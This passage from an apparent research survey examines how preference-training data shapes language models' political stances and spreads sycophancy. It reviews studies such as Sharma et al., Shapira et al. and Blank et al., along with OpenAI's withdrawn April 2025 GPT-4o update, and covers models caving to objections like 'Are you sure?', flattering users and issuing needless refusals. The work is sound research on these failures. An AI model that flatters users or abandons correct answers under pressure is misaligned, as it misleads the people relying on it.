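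The size of the political effect in actual size-ordered data is unclear, because the benchmarks that Geng and colleagues and Curci and colleagues used don't measure political stance. The closest evidence comes from SFT. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base models on one of two public sets of example answers. WildChat contains GPT-3.5's replies to real users, and 72 percent of the sampled replies on contested topics were neutral, mostly because they were refusals. Alpaca contains answers by another OpenAI model, and 67 percent of its sampled answers supported the position in question. After training on WildChat, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After training on Alpaca, its neutral share rose by 1 point and its supportive share by 15. The people who assembled these datasets wanted to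 teach models to follow instructions, but training on the data also shifted models toward the generators' stances.

A check is closer to neutral than a source rule, but a refusal such as "I can't help with that" passes a 15-word limit, so it could still become the chosen answer.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines neutrality by how people rate a model's answers. By that definition, the wording of a rule can't establish that a model is neutral, so a developer has to test the trained model.

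### What existing datasets reward

An early audit, *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), sorted preference data into seven categories of human value. Five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, the dataset Anthropic built from its crowdworkers' comparisons. They put 37 percent under information seeking and 31 percent under wisdom and knowledge, but only 3 percent under justice and rights. They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the full dataset. The mix of values was almost identical in the chosen and rejected conversations. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84 percent of the chosen conversations and 33.71 percent of the rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76 percent of both.

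These categories mostly describe what the user wanted. For example, a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel counts as wisdom and knowledge, whatever the answer is. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each conversation. Since the chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last reply, it probably often received the same text for both. The audit is therefore better evidence about the subjects in HH-RLHF than about what its labels reward. It did find some alarming labels. In one pair, the chosen reply complied with a request to make society less beneficial to women.

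Movva and colleagues look at the differences between the two answers instead. They convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a small network to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model reads examples of each feature and puts it into words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. The table gives some of their results for conversations without an objectively correct answer.

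| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
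| Reddit (SHP) | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

HH-RLHF's raters favoured refusing harmful requests, while users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, voted strongly against refusals. Developers often mix such datasets, which trains the student model on contradictory preferences. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also finds that LMArena-style votes don't favour polite answers, unlike votes in other datasets. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, safety on the RewardBench 2 benchmark improved by 37 percent without a loss in general performance.

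The features correlate with people's choices, but the reason isn't always obvious. People who voted against answers about sustainability may object to environmentalism, or they may have asked for travel tips and disliked being lectured. Still, 60 percent of raters' written explanations for their choices matched at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen absent features.

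AI-judged datasets need the same scrutiny. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several public datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including the AI-judged UltraFeedback, the model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Some of the disagreements are probably labeling mistakes, but two judges with different standards would also disagree.

### Pooling people who want different things

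Raters may disagree for reasons the dataset doesn't record. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these reasons hidden context. They imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants and learns from its users' preferences. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students.

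Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes. Information about the grant is worth 10 to a low-income student and 2 to a high-income one, while general advice is worth 1 to a low-income student and 3 to a high-income one. The grant information is worth 3.6 on average and the general advice 2.6. But four in five comparisons favour general advice, and they don't record how much the choice mattered to each user, so a reward model learns to score general advice higher by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

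When the data contains more than two answers, how a reward model ranks any two of them can depend on which others are included. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. B scores 70 percent and A scores 60 percent, so the model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A. If C were removed from the data, the model would rank A first.

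| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to both alternatives. The best-fitting rewards predict that B beats A 58 percent of the time, but raters chose B over A only 40 percent of the time. No rater likes C best, but without it in the dataset, A would get the highest reward. A developer who adds a generator can therefore change which of the other responses the student learns to write.

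Raters can also gain by lying. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 60 percent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, so A, the majority's favorite, would win.

HH-RLHF is a real example of hidden context because it combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on pairs where one answer refused a jailbreak prompt and the other complied. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 percent of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7 percent, and the combined one in 25.1 percent. To reduce this rate, they trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of that range cut the rate to 13.4 percent, and accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 points below that of the ordinary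 combined model.

A single AI judge with fixed instructions avoids pooling different people's preferences. But if the judge gets different principles for different pairs, as in *Constitutional AI*, the developer also creates hidden context by merging the labels. Applying one source rule throughout avoids this problem, unless the developer mixes the resulting pairs with judged ones.

### How far preference pairs move a model's stances

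Bhatia and colleagues tracked their models' stances through SFT and preference tuning. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent.

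The first experiments used two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with DPO, SimPO and PPO as the training methods. PPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, and its training signal fades once the chosen answer leads by a set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that these datasets hardly changed the stances the models had learned in SFT. With UltraFeedback, DPO moved no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by more than 13 points, but PPO raised support for action on climate change by 20 points and SimPO raised it by 27. The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the data. The two answers in most pairs took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style, so preference tuning had almost no difference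 in stance to learn from.

To test this explanation, they built pairs whose answers differed widely in values. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer 9,453 prompts on their topics from the same two datasets, once with instructions to support a position and once with instructions to oppose it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other the labels were reversed. The table shows how many percentage points the chosen stance gained when they trained the Llama 3B student that had started from WildChat.

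| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Action on climate change | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Action on climate change | Oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

DPO changed the student's stances a lot in either direction, PPO hardly changed them, and SimPO moved them only towards support. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO amplifies a stance the student already leans towards, but moves the student only partway towards a stance it doesn't. Their Qwen 4B student fits this, gaining 56 points of support for immigration with one set of labels but only 16 points of opposition with the other. The Llama results on abortion and climate change don't fit, because opposition rose more than support did.

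The pairs didn't always have the intended effect. Training the Llama student to prefer answers supporting racism lowered its support for racism by 7 points, perhaps because Qwen2.5-72B didn't fully follow the instruction to defend racism.

The differences between the training methods are less certain than the effect of the data. DPO ran at a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, following the settings that earlier work recommended for each method, so some of its larger effect may come from the higher rate. PPO's apparently smaller effect also depends on the starting point. In students that had started from Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points and opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 when the opposing answers were the chosen ones. The paper prints identical changes for its Llama and Qwen students here, so at least one set must be an error. It does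 seem clear that DPO on a few thousand pairs can overturn a model's stance when the two answers differ clearly in values.

### Choosing the values deliberately

Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, used such pairs to train a model to argue like a political party. They wanted to simulate the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, and ordinary chatbots were too neutral and agreeable to stick to a party's positions. For each passage of a party's manifesto, Gemma 3 27B wrote a question that a citizen might ask and a chosen answer that restated the party's policy in the first person. The rejected answer was well written but either argued from an opposing ideology or avoided taking a position. They then trained another copy of Gemma with SFT on the chosen answers and DPO on the pairs.

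The student learns which side to take from pairs that reject the opposing ideology, and learns not to stay neutral from pairs that reject a non-committal answer. A general assistant trained this way would lose the neutrality that many users expect, but this student was meant to take a side. Gemma generated the opposing answers, so they reflect its version of the opposing ideology. Taking them from a rival party's manifesto would have tied both answers in each pair to a published text.

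In the simulated talks, the largest party had the most influence in all three runs, and about 46 percent of the resulting provisions fully or partly matched the agreement the real parties signed. The models could also look up their manifestos during the talks, and no experiment separates the effect of DPO from that of SFT or the look-ups.

*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs without treating either of two conflicting values as better. GPT-4o wrote everyday dilemmas with two to five reasonable options and marked which value each option expressed. The dilemmas cover four conflicts: taking or avoiding risks, competing or collaborating, immediate or delayed rewards, and intuition or analysis. The same option can be right for a user who likes risk and wrong for one who doesn't, so the order of a pair depends on the value named in the prompt.

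People checked the options in 200 sampled scenarios and confirmed about 98 percent of the labels. They judged whether an option expresses caution, for example, not whether caution is the better choice. That is much easier to agree on than which answer is better overall, and it leaves the choice of value to the developer or user.

Training on one side of each conflict can damage a model's ability to serve the other side. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct picked a suitable option 48 percent of the time for one side and 64 percent for the other. DPO on the first side alone raised the first figure to 75 percent but lowered the second to 45, while DPO on both sides raised them to 78 and 74. Wang and colleagues' method, which trains the model to imitate the suitable answer for each side in the same training step, reached 88 and 82 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, training on one side improved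 results for both.

### Inspection and judgment

The best argument for rules is that others can examine and repeat them, which they can't do in the same way with a crowdworker's decision. A critic of the manifesto pairs can read the passage behind each chosen answer, object to the treatment of neutrality, and rebuild the dataset with a different rejected answer. Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels, which directly tests what the model learned from which answer was marked as chosen.

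Readers can sometimes inspect a rule without learning which values it rewards. From the rule "prefer the larger model", they can't tell how the larger model answers questions on immigration. The rule for the manifesto pairs is more transparent because it specifies the values it rewards and the text they come from.

Human judgment can pick up qualities that nobody thought to write down. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI answers with how they rated the answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities it did ask about. A rule written from the survey alone would have missed them. But some of these unwritten preferences are ones few people would defend on reflection. The LMArena votes against refusals, often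 in favour of toxic answers, are an example.

People also disagree, and human-judged data can preserve their disagreements if the developer records who gave each label. Movva and colleagues used a few examples from each Community Alignment rater to learn individual weights for the features, which improved predictions of that person's later choices. A source rule has no disagreement to record, and repeated votes by one AI judge reflect the judge's randomness rather than differences between people. Many human pipelines lose information about disagreement because they discard pairs on which raters differ or fit one reward model to everyone.

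Human preferences also reflect what people want from an assistant, which isn't always how they would answer themselves. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trained models on answers that people had written and voted on. Giving extra weight to either the popular or the unpopular answers made the models worse at predicting unseen human answers than weighting all answers equally. If a model already writes as people do, training it to prefer some of their answers over others makes it write less like them.

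Some projects combine written standards with human judgment. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes 5,386 preference pairs based on explicit normative frameworks. In 91 percent of them, an expert wrote the chosen answer. Experts can express distinctions that a short rule would miss, and readers can compare their answers with the framework. The drawback is that a model trained on these pairs could learn to tell an expert's writing from a model's without learning the values.

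Who has the right to choose a model's values remains an open question. Human labels are not necessarily more democratic than a developer's rule, because paid raters and visitors to a voting website don't represent everyone the model will affect, and they rarely choose the answers they vote on. A developer who writes a rule makes the decision alone, but others can at least hold the developer to that rule.

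A developer can find out much of what a source rule will reward before training on it. Movva and colleagues' method describes the differences between answers without using labels, so it would work on the outputs of a large and a small model once both had answered the prompts.

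## Sycophancy under constructed, AI-judged and human preferences

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can pass to a student model from preference pairs that show no sign of it. Comparing two models' answers reveals such a habit only if it appears in those answers. Researchers have studied sycophancy with human-judged, AI-judged and rule-constructed data, but each of the main studies covers only one or two of these.

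### How raters' approval becomes a habit

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. To see whether human raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 of HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. The effect was modest, as no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

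They then collected replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the endorsement 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly chose the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. The test was demanding because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts.

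Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a slight preference for agreement can grow into a strong habit. Suppose a user states something false, and every possible answer either agrees or corrects the error. If all agreeing answers have a reward $g$ higher than all correcting ones, the formula for the best student gives

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{correct})}\; e^{g/\beta}$$

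If raters choose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, then $g = \ln(55/45) \approx 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4, so a student that agreed 20 percent of the time before training would agree 65 percent of the time afterward. With $\beta = 1$, it would agree only 23 percent of the time. A student that never agreed with the error would be unaffected, because the formula multiplies odds that are already zero.

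Rewards vary among agreeing answers and among correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that when training is light, the student shifts towards whichever group has the higher average reward. Raters can prefer agreement most of the time and still produce a reward that favours correction. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, agreeing answers have a slightly lower average reward than correcting ones.

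To see how often rewards favour agreement, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt, using prompts in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several samples made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. This may be why Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

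Raters may like answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They haven't tested this, but many chatbots collect ratings that way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

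The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a shorter statement about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to revise its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

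Before the release, the update did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new reward.

The incident isn't a clean test of human-judged pairs, because a thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another and OpenAI had changed several things at once. But it shows that a developer can add a reward based on what users like, see good results in its tests, and still release a model it has to withdraw within days.

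Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight, which could avoid raters' biases. But OLMo 3's preference data used a size rule and an AI judge, and the model became more sycophantic anyway.

### A two-turn test

Blank and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and then objected to their answers. The 11 objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." and didn't propose a different answer. The researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 models had answered correctly, so changing an answer could only make it worse. A model's score is the share of answers it changed, averaged over the objections.

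The questions were easy, since only about 7 percent of MMLU met this condition. The models also had to reply with a single letter, which gave them no room to check their reasoning. The wording of the objection mattered a great deal. Before preference tuning, OLMo 3 7B gave in to one wording 65 percent of the time and never to another.

Its average rate was 12 percent before DPO, 32 percent after it, and 33 percent after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Size-ordered and GPT-judged pairs each made up nearly half of the DPO data, so Blank and colleagues trained separate students on each kind. They also repeated the experiment with Tülu 3 8B, whose developers had used only GPT-judged pairs. The table gives the percentage of answers that each student changed. The columns headed "wrong answer named" come from six objections, such as "But isn't the answer B?", that the main results leave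 out.

| Preference data | OLMo 3, no answer named | OLMo 3, wrong answer named | Tülu 3, no answer named | Tülu 3, wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 97.5 | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| The model's own GPT-judged pairs | 21.1 | 97.0 | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1 | 98.7 | 27.0 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 81.7 | – | – |
| OLMo 3's full dataset | 31.6 | 96.7 | 28.6 | 60.8 |

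The size-ordered pairs alone made OLMo 3 more sycophantic than the full dataset did. The paper reports 35 percent for these pairs in its main text and 38.1 percent in its detailed results. The GPT-judged pairs alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did. Six other preference-training methods, including KTO and SimPO, increased sycophancy at least as much as DPO did.

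Reversing the size-ordered pairs almost eliminated the behaviour, but it isn't a usable remedy. It lowered the student's accuracy on the full MMLU from 56 to 39 percent, partly because the student often failed to state an answer within the length limit.

Tülu 3's original GPT-judged pairs made the student less sycophantic. When Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B answered the same prompts and the size rule ordered their answers, the student's sycophancy rate more than doubled. The prompts can't explain the difference, but the new answers, the new ordering method, or both could.

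### Predicting the student from its teachers

Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6 percent of the objections that did not name an answer, and Qwen3-0.6B gave in to 0.6 percent. The student trained to prefer the large model's answers gave in far more often than either. DPO also overshot the large model's rate of bold headings.

The reward that a source rule teaches is a log-ratio of the two sources' probabilities, so Blank and colleagues tried a similar ratio as a predictor:

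$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

Here $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the chosen and rejected models give way. The log-ratio is about 3.1 when Qwen3-32B is chosen over Qwen3-0.6B, and −3.1 when the pair is reversed. They trained 15 more students on answers from other pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same family (Qwen3, OLMo 2 or Llama 3). The log-ratio accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). The GPT-judged data followed the same trend when they set $s_C$ to the average rate of all the models that had written chosen answers, and $s_R$ to the average for those that had written rejected answers.

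Larger models were usually more sycophantic in this test, so the students might instead be learning something else that comes with size. Two pairs of models, each tried in both orders, help separate these explanations. OLMo 3 7B was the student each time, and its rate before DPO was 12.5 percent.

| Chosen over rejected | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 7B | −0.5 | 11.9% |
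| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 6.6% |

In both the OLMo 2 and the Qwen3 models, the smaller model is more sycophantic. The student's sycophancy rate rose when it learned to prefer the smaller OLMo 2 model, but with Qwen3 it rose when the student learned to prefer the larger model, even though that model was slightly less sycophantic.

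Counting the original Qwen pair, which teacher was more sycophantic correctly predicts whether the student's rate rose or fell for 14 of 16 students. Which teacher was larger also predicts the direction correctly for 14. The log-ratio is a useful warning sign, but these results don't establish that students learn sycophancy itself rather than something that usually accompanies it.

### Why reading the data doesn't help

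Blank and colleagues searched OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs for examples similar to their test. Only 4 percent are conversations with several turns, and 11 of those involve a user correcting the model on a fact. In all 11, both replies do what the user asked, and the chosen one is simply better.

The chosen answers might still agree with users more often than the rejected ones in general, as they would under the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. To check, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each answer endorsed the user's view, without telling it which answers were chosen. It rated 5.93 percent of chosen answers and 6.41 percent of rejected ones as agreeing with the user.

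In pairs where exactly one answer agreed with the user, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6 percent of the time when the user was wrong and 87.3 percent of the time when the user was right. These pairs favour correcting mistaken users, so a developer who relied on this check would have found nothing wrong with the data.

The model's internal activations didn't clearly distinguish the two kinds of pair either. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, identified a direction in OLMo 3's activations associated with agreeing with a user's opinions, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. The size-ordered pairs scored 0.069 and the GPT-judged pairs 0.061, a difference within the margin of error. However, this measure may not be a good guide to sycophancy in OLMo 3, because the highest-scoring dataset consists of school maths problems and strengthening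 the direction made the model's answers only slightly more sycophantic.

### Removing the suspect pairs

If a small number of pairs caused the problem, removing them should help. Probe-based data attribution, a method that Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri introduced in 2026, tries to find such pairs. It compares a model's average internal activations on a set of test questions before and after DPO to find the direction in which training moved the model. For each training pair, it subtracts the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. A pair is suspect if this difference points in nearly the same direction as the change from training.

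Xiao and Aranguri used the method on distractor-triggered compliance, in which a distracting addition to a prompt gets a model to comply with a harmful request. Blank and colleagues report that removing the 30,000 most suspect pairs eliminated 63 percent of that behaviour and worked better than asking a language model to find the pairs responsible. They also removed as many as 60,000 pairs to reduce sycophantic agreement, with little effect.

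They also tried to concentrate the problem instead of removing it, using logit-linear selection. They gave a model the instruction "You yield to social pressure" and looked for pairs in which this instruction raised the probability of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring size-ordered pairs were at most 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random ones. With the training settings used for OLMo 3, there was no difference. The method did work on an older collection of human-judged and AI-judged data, so it can find sycophantic pairs in some data.

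Blank and colleagues conclude that nearly every pair carries a little of the signal. They found that the student's rate rose steadily with the number of randomly chosen size-ordered pairs, from 14 percent with 10,000 pairs to 27 percent with 50,000 and 33 percent with 100,000. This fits their conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a larger random sample would also contain more of any especially harmful pairs. The better evidence is that two methods that had worked elsewhere failed here.

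Filtering may therefore work for one unwanted behaviour and fail for another in the same kind of data. If the signal is spread across the pairs, removing a fifth of them won't help, since about 75,000 size-ordered pairs are enough to make the student as sycophantic as the full dataset.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

The result resembles subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which a developer tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and has it continue sequences of numbers. A student model then learns to imitate those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, although cats never appear in its training data.

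OLMo 3's data are easier to interpret than lists of numbers. They contain ordinary answers, and nobody removed every hint of the teachers' characters from them, so they could include readable traces of whatever makes a model give in to objections. Obedience is one candidate, since "Correct yourself immediately" is an instruction as well as an objection. But training on the size-ordered pairs made OLMo 3 worse at following checkable instructions, so general obedience is not an obvious explanation.

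The training also differs, since the student in subliminal learning imitates a single teacher, whereas most of OLMo 3's increase depended on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training with LoRA adapters. But Blank and colleagues got their main results while training all of the student's weights, so LoRA can't have caused them.

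### When the user names a wrong answer

The size-ordered pairs look much less harmful when the user proposes a particular wrong answer. OLMo 3 accepted such suggestions 97.5 percent of the time before DPO, which left almost no room for an increase. Tülu 3 had more room, but the size-ordered pairs lowered its rate from 71.4 to 59.7 percent. The log-ratio would predict a slight fall, because Qwen3-0.6B accepts such suggestions a little more often than Qwen3-32B does (59.1 percent compared with 54.0). Blank and colleagues write that these additional objections don't affect their findings because the ranking of the models mostly stays the same. Averaging over all 17 objections leaves the versions of Tülu 3 in the same order. On the six additional objections alone, however, the size-ordered pairs lowered Tülu 3's rate about as much as the other two datasets did.

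Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also found that different kinds of sycophancy have different origins. They tested 13 versions of five models at different points in training. Models with only pretraining already gave weight to a claim in the question, and more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected.

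Later training made every model more likely to give in to a bare objection. In Tülu 3, this tendency began with SFT and decreased with DPO, consistent with the decrease Blank and colleagues measured. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. When the objection named another option, the fully or partly trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly.

Yang and colleagues argue that preference tuning isn't the main cause of sycophancy. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training with three other tests. One uses increasingly forceful rebuttals, another measures agreement with a user's opinions, and the third measures validation of users who ask for personal advice.

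| Model | Test | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Rebuttals | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Personal advice | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Rebuttals | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Opinions | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Personal advice | 76.6% | 74.2% |

OLMo 3's scores rose by only 2 to 4 points. SmolLM3's preference data also include pairs that favor Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, but none of its scores rose. That is harder to explain under the theory that size-ordered pairs spread sycophancy.

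The two studies of OLMo 3 are consistent. The rebuttals that Yang and colleagues used put more pressure on the model than a bare objection does, and the SFT version already gave in to them most of the time. This left less room for preference tuning to raise that rate than there is with a bare objection. The results therefore show that size-ordered pairs made OLMo 3 much more likely to give in to a bare objection, but not that they made it much more sycophantic in general.

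Human preferences could also influence a student model before it trains on any preference pairs because, as Yang and colleagues point out, much SFT data comes from leading models that have already been preference-tuned.

### Separating the judge from the generators

The experiments with OLMo 3 can't show how much the GPT judge reduced sycophancy, because the judged pairs also came from many more generators. Blank and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to choose answers from capable models, which are often more sycophantic, but that a varied pool of generators makes the average difference between chosen and rejected answers less extreme. If so, much of the reduction in sycophancy comes from the varied pool.

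A more direct test would have a judge relabel the answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, as Geng and colleagues did with two smaller Qwen models when they measured general ability. If the judge preferred the larger model's answer in 95 percent of pairs, the log-ratio of the average rates would fall only from about 3.1 to 2.3, and the student would probably still become much more sycophantic. Labels from human raters would have the same problem, because the raters would presumably prefer the larger model's answer nearly every time and might never see it give in to a user.

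Blank and colleagues trained only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in larger models. They advise taking chosen and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge choose from a large pool. A developer can measure those levels with the same 1,000 questions before building any pairs. The results with named answers suggest testing several kinds of pressure, since two models that differ greatly under one kind may hardly differ under another.

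## Cost and coverage

Blank and colleagues advise having a judge choose from a large pool of models, which costs more than applying a size rule to two models. Paying people to choose costs far more still. The value of the extra spending depends partly on how well the resulting pairs cover the behaviour, subjects and people that matter to the developer.

### The same budget spent on people and on a judge

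Comparisons of human and AI labels usually use the same number of pairs for each, which hides the difference in price. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave each the same budget. They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to hold helpful conversations and to summarize Reddit posts, using SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the pairs. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. A model's win rate is the share of its answers that the judge preferred.

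A human-judged pair was priced at $1.30, and an AI-judged pair at $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization. The table shows roughly how many pairs a given budget buys at these prices.

| Budget | Human-judged pairs | AI-judged pairs, helpfulness | AI-judged pairs, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tried | not tried |

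At every budget up to $1,000, the AI-judged pairs did at least as well as the human-judged ones. Most of their benefit came within the first few hundred dollars for helpfulness and the first $100 for summarization. By then, the win rates of student models trained on Nvidia's human comparisons had barely changed.

After that, the AI-judged data stopped helping. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent when the budget rose to $1,000, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that one small generator and one judge add little new information after the first tens of thousands of pairs. They recommend tracking the share of unfinished answers during training as a simple warning sign, though a steady share doesn't prove that training is going well.

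Results from human-judged data kept improving as the budget grew. At $13,000, they passed the best result from AI-judged data on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, they didn't catch up for any of the three models. Llama's best summarization win rate was 59 percent with human-judged data and 72 percent with AI-judged data. Qwen could already summarize fairly well before training, and its win rate fell from 41 to 20 percent with 230 human-judged pairs. It took about 6,000 pairs ($7,800) to recover and reached only 53 percent with 12,000 pairs ($15,600).

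The 10,000 human pairs cost $13,000, while $100 buys about as many AI-judged pairs on helpfulness. So for two of the three students, human pairs were better than a similar number of AI-judged pairs, and their only disadvantage was price. On summarization, human pairs were probably worse even in equal numbers, since most of the gain from AI-judged data came with the first 5,200 pairs.

### How far to trust the result

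The generator was the SFT version of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. A stronger generator might raise the ceiling or reach the same ceiling at a different cost. The students were similar in size and trained with LoRA adapters, so larger models might respond differently.

The price also excludes the generator's earlier training. Its developers had trained it on answers from people and from GPT-4o, while the students had no such training. SFT on the generator's answers lets a student benefit from that earlier training for a fraction of a cent per answer.

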